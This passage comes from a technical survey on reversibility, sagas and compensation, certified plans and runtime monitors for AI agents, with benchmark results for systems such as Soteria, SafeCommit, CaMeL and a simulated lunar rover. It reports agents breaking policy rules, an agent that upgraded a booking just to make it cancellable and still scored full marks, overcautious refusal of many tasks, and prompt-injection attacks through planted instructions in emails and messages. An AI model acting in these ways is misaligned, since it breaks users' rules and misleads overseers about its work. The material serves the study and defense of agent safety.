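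Their solution, the *saga*, splits a long task into smaller transactions *T₁, …, Tₙ*. Each step commits by itself and releases its locks. Every step *Tᵢ* except the last also has a compensating transaction *Cᵢ*. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*

*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁  for some j from 0 to n − 1*

Suppose a trip consists of a flight, a hotel room and a rental car, and the last of these is unavailable:

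1. *T₁* books a $400 flight and commits.
2. *T₂* books the hotel room and commits.
3. *T₃* tries to book a car, but the rental company has none left. The database uses its log to discard anything *T₃* had already written.
4. *C₂* cancels the hotel room.
5. *C₁* cancels the flight, and the airline refunds $350 after deducting a $50 fee.

The traveler again has no bookings but has lost $50. Another guest may also have found the hotel full between *T₂* and *C₂* and gone elsewhere. The compensations run in reverse order because a later step can depend on an earlier one. If the hotel had given a discount to passengers on that flight, canceling the flight first would leave a booking that violated the hotel's terms.

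*C₁* must subtract one from the current number of reservations, not restore the old number. Suppose the flight had 120 reservations before *T₁* and 121 afterwards, and three more people book before the cancellation, making 124. *C₁* has to reduce the total to 123, because restoring 120 would erase the other three people's reservations.

Other users can see the state between any two steps, so every such state has to make sense by itself. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a transfer that withdraws money in one step and deposits it two steps later. An audit between those steps would find money missing. They recommend recording the money in the database as funds in transit, so the totals are always correct.

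A checker has more executions to verify when a plan is a saga. A plan with five steps has six permitted sequences, one in which everything succeeds and five that stop early and compensate. Each compensation also has preconditions that must hold when it runs, possibly hours after the step it offsets. For example, if a hotel allows free cancellation until 6 p.m., the traveler can use it as a compensation only until then.

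### Going forward instead of back

A saga can also recover by finishing the task, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call *forward recovery*. This requires *save-points*, stored copies of the program's progress. Suppose the system saves its progress after *T₂*, completes *T₃*, and crashes during *T₄*. It discards the unfinished *T₄*, compensates *T₃*, and restarts from the save-point by running *T₃* again.

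If the system saves its progress before every step, it can discard an interrupted step and try it again, so it needs no compensating actions to undo earlier steps. This works for a bank that calculates interest on thousands of accounts, because each calculation succeeds if the system repeats it often enough. Retrying would not help a traveler whose rental company had no cars all week, but a plan with a second rental company or a train as an alternative could still go forward.

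Parallel branches can make a save-point useless. Suppose one branch of the plan books a flight, and a second branch starts arranging an airport transfer for it and saves its progress. If a crash forces the system to cancel the flight and book again, the second branch's save-point refers to a canceled flight, so that branch has to start again too. This problem is known as *cascading rollback*.

### When a compensation fails

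Compensations are ordinary actions and can fail like any other. If a saga has to run five of them, and each succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is

*0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951*

If a rollback runs five compensations and each independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, about one rollback in twenty will leave something in place. With 20 compensations, the chance of complete success drops to 82 percent. If the failures in the five-compensation case instead share a cause, such as a network outage that stops all five together, the rollback succeeds 99 percent of the time and undoes nothing in the other 1 percent.

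Retrying helps if the cause is temporary. If each compensation gets a second, independent attempt, also with a 99 percent chance of success, all five succeed in 99.95 percent of rollbacks. But a bug will probably cause the same failure every time, and the system can then neither finish nor abandon the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version of the compensation that uses a different method, or having a programmer correct the fault while the saga waits. They admit that the second option is inelegant, but the waiting saga holds no locks, so it does not delay other transactions.

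A retry can do harm if the first attempt succeeded. Suppose the system requests the $350 refund and receives no reply. Either the request never arrived, or the airline paid and the reply was lost. If the airline has already paid, a second request may bring the total to $700. A compensation should therefore be *idempotent*, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, it should use "cancel booking 4711" rather than "subtract one from the number of reservations".

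Within a single database, a compensation that subtracts one is safe, because the log shows whether it committed before a crash. An airline, a hotel and a rental company share no such log, so each compensation request needs an identifier that the receiving service recognizes, like the token that *Sovereign Execution Broker* sends with each change. The original booking requests need identifiers too. The blog post *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes a traveler who tries again after an error and books every part of the trip twice.

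An ordinary database can undo a transaction using the values in its log, but a saga also needs code to recover. If the program that cancels hotel rooms is missing after a crash, the system can't undo the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore propose that the first step store the code for all later steps and compensations in the database. In a certified plan, this also lets the checker approve the compensations before execution, so nobody has to improvise one under pressure.

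### Reversibility as a planning problem

Research on automated planning defines reversibility without reference to databases. Write *a[s]* for the state that results when an agent performs action *a* in state *s*. The action is *reversible* in *s* if the agent has some sequence of actions *π* that leads back:

*π[a[s]] = s*

Loading a package onto a truck is reversible if the agent can unload it at the same place. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007), in *On Reversing Actions*, distinguish actions that an agent can undo from committed choices. They also point out that an agent in ordinary planning knows its goal, whereas an agent trying to reverse an action generally does not know the exact state it has to return to.

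Undoing a reversible action can require a record of the earlier state. Suppose an action sets a web server's connection limit to 400, whatever it was before. If the limit was 100, the agent can reverse the change by setting it back to 100, and if it was 250, by setting it back to 250. The server looks the same after the action in both cases, so the agent can't tell which reversal is right unless someone saved the old value.

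*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a stronger property, *uniform reversibility*. An action has it if one fixed sequence, the *reverse plan*, undoes the action in every state under consideration. Unloading the package is such a plan. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, restates from earlier work a simple criterion for uniform reversibility in all possible states. The action and its reverse plan may involve only those parts of the state that the action's precondition fixes. An action that changes the limit "from 100 to 400", and can run only if the limit is 100, meets this criterion. The old value is part of the action's definition, so "from 400 to 100" always reverses it.

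Eiter and colleagues show that determining whether an action is reversible is intractable in general. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) reports that work from 2020 established that deciding whether an action is reversible throughout a given set of states is *PSPACE-complete*. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. A program can solve such problems with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long.

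Deciding whether an action can be reversed is at least as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. The proof starts with any planning problem that has an initial state and a goal, and adds a blank state, an action "start" that turns the blank state into the initial state, and an action "end" that turns any state meeting the goal back into the blank one. The agent can undo "start" only by reaching the goal and then using "end". "Start" is therefore reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution, so a fast test for reversibility would also be a fast test for whether a plan exists.

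Uncertain outcomes make reversibility harder to decide. Med and colleagues distinguish *weak* reversibility, where every outcome has some chance of being reversed, from *strong* reversibility, where one strategy eventually succeeds whatever happens. Deciding weak reversibility is still PSPACE-complete, but deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so any correct method needs exponential time in the worst cases. In later work, Morak and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide reversibility for general action templates and an arbitrary logical condition on the states.

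These are worst-case results, so they mainly rule out a general tool that quickly classifies every action. Many actions have an obvious inverse. Limiting the length of the reverse plan doesn't remove the difficulty. Morak and colleagues found in 2020 that checking for reverse plans of moderate length is harder than finding ordinary plans of that length. Eiter and colleagues avoid some of the work by building a library of reverse plans in advance. An agent can then quickly assemble the plan it needs from the library, in some cases in time proportional to the length of the input.

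A certify-then-execute system can also require the planner to find a reverse plan for each action and submit the two together. The checker then only needs to replay the reverse plan from the state after the action and compare the result with the state before the action, which is fast when the reverse plan is short.

### Reversible, but at what cost

A reversible action can still be expensive to undo. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore ask whether an agent can undo an action within a fixed budget. In their example of an agent shopping online, returning a delivered item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1.

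Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 unit to undo. The agent removes the item or, if the product has become unavailable, repeats its search. After placing an order, the agent can get back to a full cart for 3 units if the seller has not shipped the item, by canceling, searching and adding the item again. If the item has shipped, returning it and refilling the cart costs 12. Adding an item can also fail, and the agent then has to search again. This can happen any number of times, so the total cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before it takes an action whose undo cost has no acceptable limit.

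The unlimited cost comes from the strict definition of reversal, which requires the item to be back in the cart. A customer who regrets a purchase usually wants the money back and does not care about the cart. In the example, getting the money back takes one action and costs at most 10 units. The cost of an acceptable compensation may be more useful than the cost of exact reversal for deciding when to ask a person.

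### Three conditions for exact restoration

A system can put back the exact earlier state only if three conditions hold:

- It fully recorded the earlier state.
- It has the authority to write that state back.
- Nobody outside the system has seen the change or acted on it.

An uncommitted database transaction meets all three conditions. The log contains the old values, the database can write to its own storage, and locks keep other transactions away from the change. The canceled trip meets only some of the conditions. Even with a perfect record of the airline's seats, a travel agency can't write to the airline's database, and the hotel may already have turned away another guest.

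An incomplete record limits what a rollback can restore. A saved copy of a web server's configuration contains its settings but not its open connections. Restoring the file brings back the old settings, but customers whose connections broke during the change still have to log in again. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, giving the agent more authority or a better planner will not recover it.

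A bounded action set can leave an agent without the authority to undo its own actions. For example, an agent that may delete user accounts but not create them can't restore one it deleted by mistake. Revoking all outstanding certificates during an incident, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* allows, can also prevent restoration, because it cancels any certificate approved in advance for a rollback when the operator is likely to need one. A designer should decide beforehand who may still authorize reversals during an incident.

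Restoring a system's earlier state doesn't reverse what outsiders did in the meantime. If an agent mistakenly makes a private folder public for ten minutes, it can restore the permissions exactly, but anyone who downloaded the files still has them. Likewise, a trading firm can't withdraw an order that another trader has filled, as Knight Capital found in 2012.

A planning model can easily omit outside observers. If it has facts for whether a folder is "public" or "private" but none for who has read it, making the folder public counts as reversible. Any checker will confirm the one-step reverse plan of making it private again, because that plan is correct within the model. But anyone who read the files while they were public still knows what they contain.

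### How a snapshot can erase someone else's work

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's entire state at one moment. It may contain a complete record, and the operator may have full authority to restore it, but restoring it is still risky if other people use the system. Consider one morning on the web server:

| Time | Event | Connection limit | Attacker's address blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent takes a snapshot | 100 | no |
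| 10:05 | The agent raises the limit | 400 | no |
| 10:20 | A colleague blocks an attacker | 400 | yes |
| 10:30 | The agent restores the snapshot | 100 | no |

The agent restored the snapshot to undo its own change, but this also unblocked the attacker. No component failed, and the server is in exactly the state that the snapshot recorded.

It would be safer for the agent to set only the limit back to 100, and only if it is still 400. If someone else has changed the limit since, the conditional write fails and a person can look into it. The colleague's block remains in either case.

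Undoing a single change can produce a combination that nobody has tested. If the colleague had instead moved a second website onto the server at 10:20 because the server could now handle 400 connections, rolling the limit back to 100 might leave both websites short of connections. The server has never run with the old limit and the new website together. The checker should therefore treat a rollback as a new plan that starts from the current state.

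### What replaces rollback in physical systems

A robot can't restore the earlier state of the world. It can carry a dropped glass back to the shelf, but the glass is still broken, and the battery charge it used is gone. Physical systems therefore aim for an acceptable state, which they can reach by stopping, retreating or carrying on.

Stopping works if the system has a *safe hold*, a state in which it can wait for help without causing further harm. A robot arm can brake and lock its joints. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically shuts down nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. A safe hold rarely means switching everything off, because the arm must still support any heavy part it is carrying and the spacecraft must still maintain its orientation.

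Some safe holds also have a time limit. A drone that needs 200 watts to hover and has 100 watt-hours left in its battery can wait for 30 minutes before it falls, so the plan must include a landing within that time. An airplane can't stop in the air, so the nearest equivalent is to circle while it has fuel.

Retreat means returning to an earlier position, usually along the same path. A robot arm that meets an unexpected obstacle inside a machine can often back out the way it came, because that path was free a moment ago. But a part may have since fallen into the path, or the arm may have picked up something too wide to fit, so the arm has to check the path on the way back too.

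Sometimes the safest action is to continue, which is the physical counterpart of forward recovery. An airplane moving down the runway at 70 meters per second needs about 817 meters to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². If only 700 meters of runway remain, the pilot has to take off even if an engine has just failed. Pilots calculate a decision speed before each flight and can abandon the takeoff only below that speed.

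The right fallback can therefore change from one second to the next. Stopping on any fault, for example, would be correct at the beginning of the runway but disastrous near the end. A certified plan for a physical system needs an approved fallback for every stage and must specify when each one stops being available.

### Why irreversible steps come late

An action is irreversible if the system can't undo its effect with the means it has. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. They consider a mailed letter or a printed check easier to handle, because the sender can follow the letter with an explanation or ask the bank to stop payment on the check.

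Placing an irreversible action late reduces the number of later steps that can fail once it has taken effect. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an independent 2 percent chance of failing, and one of them is irreversible. If that step comes first and succeeds, the chance that a later step fails is

*1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 percent*

If the irreversible step comes third, the chance that a later step fails is 4 percent. If it comes last, no later step can fail, and the system can still go back if an earlier one does. When booking a trip, the agency should first reserve a car and a hotel room that allow free cancellation, then buy the nonrefundable flight.

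Some steps, such as sending a receipt after a payment, can only follow the irreversible step. Ideally, the system can safely repeat these until they succeed, which is called forward recovery. The reversible steps then come first, followed by the irreversible step and finally the repeatable ones. Among the reversible steps, it makes sense to start with those most likely to fail, because a failure then leaves fewer completed steps to compensate.

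Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, recommend that language-model agents defer irreversible steps in tasks where users may change their minds halfway. They argue that a better model wouldn't remove the problem, because no model can unsend a delivered email. Their formal result on this point follows directly from how they define irreversible actions, so it adds little evidence, but the practical advice is sound. They also recommend changing the tools, for example by adding operations that compensate for earlier ones. If a mail server waits 30 seconds before sending, every email can be cancelled during that time. If a deletion tool moves files to a trash folder, they can be recovered until someone empties it.

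Waiting can also cause problems. The last seat on the flight may sell out while the agency arranges the hotel, so it may be better to buy the seat first and accept the risk of losing the fare. Waiting also gives conditions more time to change after approval, so the executor should check the preconditions again immediately before the irreversible step.

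## Experiments with certified plans

Checking plans and actions takes time and can stop an agent from doing useful work. Researchers have measured these effects for *Soteria*, the lunar rover's replanning method, and the systems SafeCommit and CaMeL. In some tests, agents completed far more tasks with the checks than without them, and in others far fewer.

### Soteria on 207 tasks

He and colleagues used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, in which a language model plays the customer and talks to the agent over several turns. They added 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and command-line tools. They tested four language models as the agent, giving each model one attempt per task.

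Each model also worked under four alternatives to *Soteria*. In the simplest, the model had only the written policy. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge every proposed action. AgentSpec compares each action with formal rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) checks preconditions and conditions that must always hold.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four. A *clean* completion reaches the intended result without breaking any rule.

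| Tasks and model | Completed, no safeguards | Clean, no safeguards | Violations, no safeguards | Clean, best alternative | Clean, *Soteria* | Cost per task, no safeguards → *Soteria* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 34% | 29 | 50% | 60% | $0.031 → $0.125 |
| Airline, Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 11 | 56% | 88% | $0.318 → $0.796 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 25 | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 → $0.154 |
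| Retail, Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 → $0.640 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 42 | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 → $0.033 |
| Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 → $0.431 |

*Soteria* had no violations with any model, so all its completions were clean. On the retail tasks and Toolathlon, these two models achieved no more clean completions with any of the three rival safeguards than without safeguards.

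The largest gain, with Opus on the retail tasks, came mostly from completing required changes rather than preventing violations. Without safeguards, the model often looked up everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the change in 57 percent of the tasks that required one. With *Soteria*, it made the change in all of them, because the plan specified which change to make and when.

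*Soteria* costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan at every turn. The cost per clean completion may be a fairer measure. For Opus, this cost rose from $0.61 to $0.90 on the airline tasks but fell from $0.80 to $0.71 on the retail tasks. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, it fell from $8.36 to $2.32.

On Toolathlon, *Soteria* reduced the number of tasks completed. Without safeguards, Opus reached the intended result in 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in 8 of those 13. With *Soteria*, it completed 8 tasks, all without breaking a rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 7 tasks without safeguards and 4 with *Soteria*.

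Whether this is a loss depends on how much the rules matter. Some are serious, such as a ban on deleting resources in production, but the most common violation was writing a file without looking at the directory first or reading the file back afterwards. A user who only wants the correct file would prefer 13 completions to 8, but if every rule must be followed, 8 is better than the 5 clean completions that Opus produced alone.

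He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing *Soteria* three planning retries instead of eight to save money. *Soteria* averaged 50.8 percent clean completions and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Soteria*'s ten-point lead in the table, which is based on single attempts, may therefore be partly chance or depend on the extra retries. The difference in violations was clearer, with none for *Soteria* in any run and an average of 4.4 for AgentSpec.

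The comparison also favors *Soteria* in one respect. The researchers set the models to low reasoning effort where they could, and *Soteria* then made additional planning calls. They did not test whether a model would do as well if the same money went toward longer reasoning.

### What the plan did and what the monitor did

*Soteria* combines a verified plan with a runtime monitor, so its overall results do not show which of the two prevented the violations. He and colleagues therefore added the components one at a time on the airline tasks:

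| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: clean | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| All of these plus the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

With verification, violations fell from 13 to 10 for one model and from 27 to 24 for the other. In the five repeated runs, the number of violations without safeguards had a standard deviation of 4.2, so a difference of three between single runs could easily be chance. The monitor eliminated all the remaining violations.

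Verification had so little effect because the executor does not have to follow the verified plan. In these tests, the executor is a language model that receives the plan as a list of remaining steps and can still choose other tools. With sub-plans available, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, but the agent still committed 12 violations without a monitor. Most of these probably occurred because the agent departed from the plan.

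*Soteria* has a strict mode that permits only the actions in a verified plan, which would be the proper test of certify-then-execute. However, the published scores come from the looser mode with the monitor.

The table also has no row for the monitor without a plan. AgentSpec comes closest because the researchers translated their own specifications into its format, but it had 8 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Gemini, while *Soteria*'s monitor had none. The two therefore do not enforce the same rules equally well, and comparing them cannot isolate what the plan contributed. The researchers also did not run this test for Opus on the retail tasks, where *Soteria* made the largest difference.

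### What 100 percent conformance measures

The conformance score counts violations of the same specifications that the monitor enforces. A perfect score on a rule such as "check for flown flights before canceling" therefore means that the monitor works as intended, which is useful to know, but the score would be the same if the rule were wrong.

A monitor, however, cannot make an agent meet an obligation to act later, such as reading a file back after writing it. Zero violations of such rules are therefore some evidence about the plan and the executor. But fewer writes also leave fewer chances to break the rules, and with Gemini the number of writes on Toolathlon fell from 281 without safeguards to 62 with *Soteria*.

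He and colleagues corrected the specifications while auditing the results. This probably made the formulas more accurate, but it also means that the 100 percent result does not test them independently. For instance, the compensation formula still accepts $100 per passenger for a mere delay, so an agent that overpaid in this way would count as conformant.

The benchmark's own scoring can miss policy violations. The unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class just to make it eligible for cancellation, and still got full marks because the database ended up in the expected state. A stronger test would freeze the formulas before the first run and have people who did not write them compare the logs with the airline's written policy.

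### The lunar rover

Huang and colleagues tested their method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, in two kinds of simulation but not on a physical rover. The simpler kind draws the outcome of each action at random, which makes it possible to run hundreds of thousands of trials. The other simulates the rover's physics, cameras and arm in detail, and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to write the plans.

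The researchers count an action as hazardous if it is irreversible and starts while one of its preconditions is false. In 21,000 of the simple trials, every observation was correct, but the researchers corrupted the plans or the inventory. In the extreme cases, they corrupted every plan with an irreversible action or every inventory entry. The executor took no hazardous action in any of these trials. The trials satisfy the assumptions of the safety theorem, so a hazardous action would have revealed a software bug. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the program implements the method correctly.

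For comparison, the researchers ran the same trials with an executor that treats irreversible actions like reversible ones and acts unless it knows a precondition to be false. It took a hazardous action in 7 percent of the trials. They replayed all 2,033 of its trials with a hazardous action, including some with faulty sensors, and found that almost all resulted from missing information. In 1,405, the precondition that turned out to be false had never been checked, and in 616 a check had been inconclusive. The other 12 resulted from a false inventory entry, and none from the faults that the researchers had put into the plans.

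The 58 runs in the detailed simulation had no hazardous action either. The language model proposed an irreversible action with an unsettled precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted 4 more such proposals. The executor held back all 23. The executor that acts on assumptions received 21 similar proposals in 36 runs and carried them all out. Eight were hazardous, including six attempts to hand over cargo at a stand that was already occupied. In all six, the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover could not retrieve it.

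Fifty-eight runs are few for a safety claim. If the runs are independent, a system with a true rate of one hazardous run in 20 would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 58 without a hazardous one.

### The time that checking took

A third executor in the tests verified every precondition, even for reversible actions. It also took no hazardous actions in the 21,000 trials, so the safety came entirely from the rule for irreversible actions. But its median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 for the method of Huang and colleagues.

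Acting on assumptions was often faster. On the nine missions with faults, obstacles or wrong records, the median run took 801 seconds that way and 991 seconds with the researchers' method. The difference was largest in a delivery where the locations of three items were mixed up in the inventory. The rover had to read a serial number after picking up the cargo, but it could read only with an empty gripper. The reading took 5.7 seconds, but putting the cargo back and picking it up again took more than eight minutes.

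These times exclude the language model's running time, because the mission clock stopped while it ran. In a median run with the researchers' method, the planner calls took another 744 seconds. That delay could matter a great deal on a real mission, since the rover usually had only about 616 seconds to request permission from Earth. A slow planner might end more missions in a safe hold, but it would not make the rover less safe.

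The method completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with unforeseen complications, such as a closed shutter that made a power unit overheat again after every reset. In one kind of run, a second fault appeared during the repair. The rover had replaced a failed battery module when a temperature warning arrived at 958.7 seconds, after Earth had set. The plan changed 0.1 seconds later on the mission clock, and the rover opened the shutter, waited three minutes for the power unit to cool, and reset it successfully.

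Procedures written beforehand for two established space-automation systems, PLEXIL and EUROPA, completed none of these missions. This was expected, because the missions were chosen to go beyond those procedures, and both systems stopped and requested help as intended. After engineers learned the causes and revised the procedures, which took 39 minutes for PLEXIL and just under four hours for EUROPA, PLEXIL completed four of six missions and EUROPA all six. On routine deliveries, the handwritten procedures needed less than 8 minutes, compared with 20 for the language model's plans. The new method is therefore most useful when a fault is unforeseen and nobody on Earth can revise a procedure in time.

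### When the observations were wrong

The safety theorem assumes correct measurements, so Huang and colleagues also ran trials in which some measurements were wrong:

| Share of wrong observations | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 percent | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5 percent | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 4 of 1,000 |

The number stayed low because a wrong observation is dangerous only if it determines whether a precondition of an irreversible action holds. Many missions, such as resetting a breaker, have no irreversible action, so the rate would be higher among missions that have one.

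In the detailed simulation, 0.72 percent of sensor values were wrong, well below the level at which hazardous actions appeared. But 85 percent of the values were serial-number readings, which were unusually reliable. The sensor that reports whether the gripper is holding something was wrong in 3 of 64 readings, or 4.7 percent, so the average error rate is a poor guide for an action whose precondition depends on the worst sensor.

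The trials also drew every error independently, but on the Moon, low sunlight or dust on a lens could spoil many readings at once, including a second reading meant to confirm the first. The researchers injected sensor errors only in trials with correct inventories and no planner faults, so the results do not cover all three problems together.

### Acting only if every possibility is safe

The rover's executor marks each fact as true, false or undecided. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) instead keeps a list of complete descriptions of the world that could still be true. An agent may take an action only if it is safe in all of them.

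Suppose an agent recorded earlier that a folder holds temporary files and now plans to delete the folder. Someone may have since started using it for shared results, which would make deletion harmful, so the agent first checks who owns the folder. If the check rules this out, the agent can proceed. If no check would help, it waits, asks a person or gives up.

To decide which possibilities to keep, the system gives each a score for how badly it fits the evidence and drops those above a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier cases in which the truth is known. With 2,000 such cases and a 5 percent risk target, it is the 1,901st-lowest score that a true description received, so a new true description should stay on the list about 95 percent of the time. Write *W* for the list, *w\** for the true state and *α* for the risk target. An approved action can be unsafe only if the true state is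 missing from the list:

*P(unsafe action) ≤ P(w\* ∉ W) ≤ α*

Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six possible states per task and checks that always give the right answer:

| Method | Tasks completed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest state | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| Check one possibility at random, then act on the best guess | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Act only if safe in every state, no checks allowed | 44.7% | 2.5% |
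| Act only if safe in every state, with checks | 97.4% | 2.6% |

The certificate without checks made the agent safer mainly by making it refuse more than half the tasks. With an average of 0.55 checks per task, the agent completed nearly all of them, though a single random check achieved most of this improvement. The certificate and the better choice of checks together reduced unsafe actions from 4.8 to 2.6 percent.

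A stricter risk target of 1 percent lowered unsafe actions to 0.6 percent and raised completions to 99.4 percent, but required slightly more checks. The extra checks had little downside here because every check was harmless and reliable. They would be a bigger drawback for an agent that has to ask a busy colleague or reads an outdated directory.

The bound breaks down if nobody thought of the true state in the first place. If that happens with probability *β*, the bound becomes

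*P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)·α*

When the researchers left the true state out of the possible states the agent considered in about 10 percent of tasks, unsafe actions rose from 2.6 to 10.1 percent. The agent never fell back on asking or waiting in these tests because it had no signal that a possibility was missing, and more careful calibration would not have helped.

The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. If an agent makes 20 independent decisions, each with a 2.6 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is

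*1 − 0.974²⁰ ≈ 41 percent*

Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge this and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. With 20 decisions and a total risk of 5 percent, each decision could carry only 0.25 percent. They describe their results as a test of the mechanism and warn against using the code as a production safety layer.

### Fixing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects agents against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model that sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools writes a Python program. A second model, with no access to tools, processes the outside content. The content can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new action.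 The system also tracks where each value came from and can apply security policies to every tool call.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only who determines the plan. The plan may still be a bad way to do what the user asked, and without security policies, hidden text could still distort the values the plan passes to its tools. The protection also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents, because untrusted output from one agent can become part of another's trusted instructions.

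Several teams have measured how much CaMeL limits an agent's usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defense, CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. But when there was no attack, it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while the rival defense completed 59. The researchers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

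Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with an extension of CaMeL for groups of agents and found that the loss in completed tasks tended to be smaller for more capable models. They ran the tests without security policies because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose.

Writing the whole program in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Programs for AgentDojo tasks average about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adaptation for computer use needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because the program has to allow for windows, error messages and buttons that may or may not appear.

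Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) avoid this problem in *Language-Based Agent Control* by checking one piece of the program at a time. Their agent writes a short program in Haskell, a language whose type system can restrict what a program may do. If the program passes the type check, it runs and can call the agent again to write the next piece based on what it has found. Each new piece must pass under the same or stricter restrictions. For example, an agent that compiles a bibliography can look at its first search results before choosing the next search, but it can only add entries that came from an approved database. With a range of models, this design completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody has approved the complete sequence of actions before it starts.

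Protection can also help agents complete more tasks when they are under attack. *APEX* (2026) likewise fixes a contract for the task before the agent reads untrusted content. On five of six benchmarks, agents under attack completed more of their original tasks with this protection than without it. On one of those five, the rate rose from 41 to 76 percent, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction continues with its real work. The net effect of such a defense on task completion therefore depends on how often attacks occur.

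### How far the results carry over

All these experiments took place in simulated environments, and the researchers who proposed each method generally also wrote its rules, possible states or sensor models. Such choices can change a result considerably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) criticizes evaluations that assume a clean environment. In its experiments, agents lost 3.6 percent of their passes on matched tasks when planted instructions appeared in an email and 24.3 percent when the instructions appeared in a text message.

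The tests also differ in how far conditions could depart from what the plan assumed. The lunar tests went furthest, with dropped parts, false records, new faults and faulty sensors. *SafeCommit* covers outdated and poisoned memories, but the true state stays the same while the agent checks it. The CaMeL tests focus on hostile content. He et al. report no test in which someone else changed a reservation after the checker had approved the plan, although such changes are common in real systems.

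The gains and losses are therefore unlikely to be the same size in other settings. An airline that adopted *Soteria* should not expect Opus to complete 88 percent of its customers' requests, and CaMeL's losses depend on the chosen security policies.

A more robust finding is that a check immediately before an action prevents the violations it can detect. This follows from how the monitor and the rover's executor work, and the experiments confirm that the software works as designed. The finding doesn't depend on realistic tasks, but it does require correct rules and reasonably reliable observations.

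An agent also seems to need a way to continue after a refusal. *SafeCommit* completed less than half its tasks until the agent could check its assumptions. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and Opus had fewer clean completions with safeguards that only blocked actions than with no safeguards. The tests used different tasks and methods, so a quirk of one simulator is less likely to explain the pattern.

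The value of verifying the whole plan in advance remains uncertain. A proof can guarantee a required later step, which no monitor can do, but the tests did not isolate how much this guarantee contributed. A better experiment would compare *Soteria*'s monitor alone, its strict mode alone, and the two together on the same tasks, with the rules frozen and the records changing while the agent works.

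## Experiments and surveys on undoing actions

When an action turns out to be a mistake after it has run, earlier checks can no longer help, and the system has to undo the action. In 2026, several research groups tested how well software agents can do this.

### Five classes of action

Permission to use a tool does not establish that the agent can undo a mistake made with it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore propose rating tools by how well someone could recover from their effects. They rated 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software:

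| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, authority to write it back, and no outside observer | Act, then report | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
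| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible, as after disclosing something to outsiders | Never act alone | 115 |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration. A tool's class can depend on its arguments, and a call that the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4.

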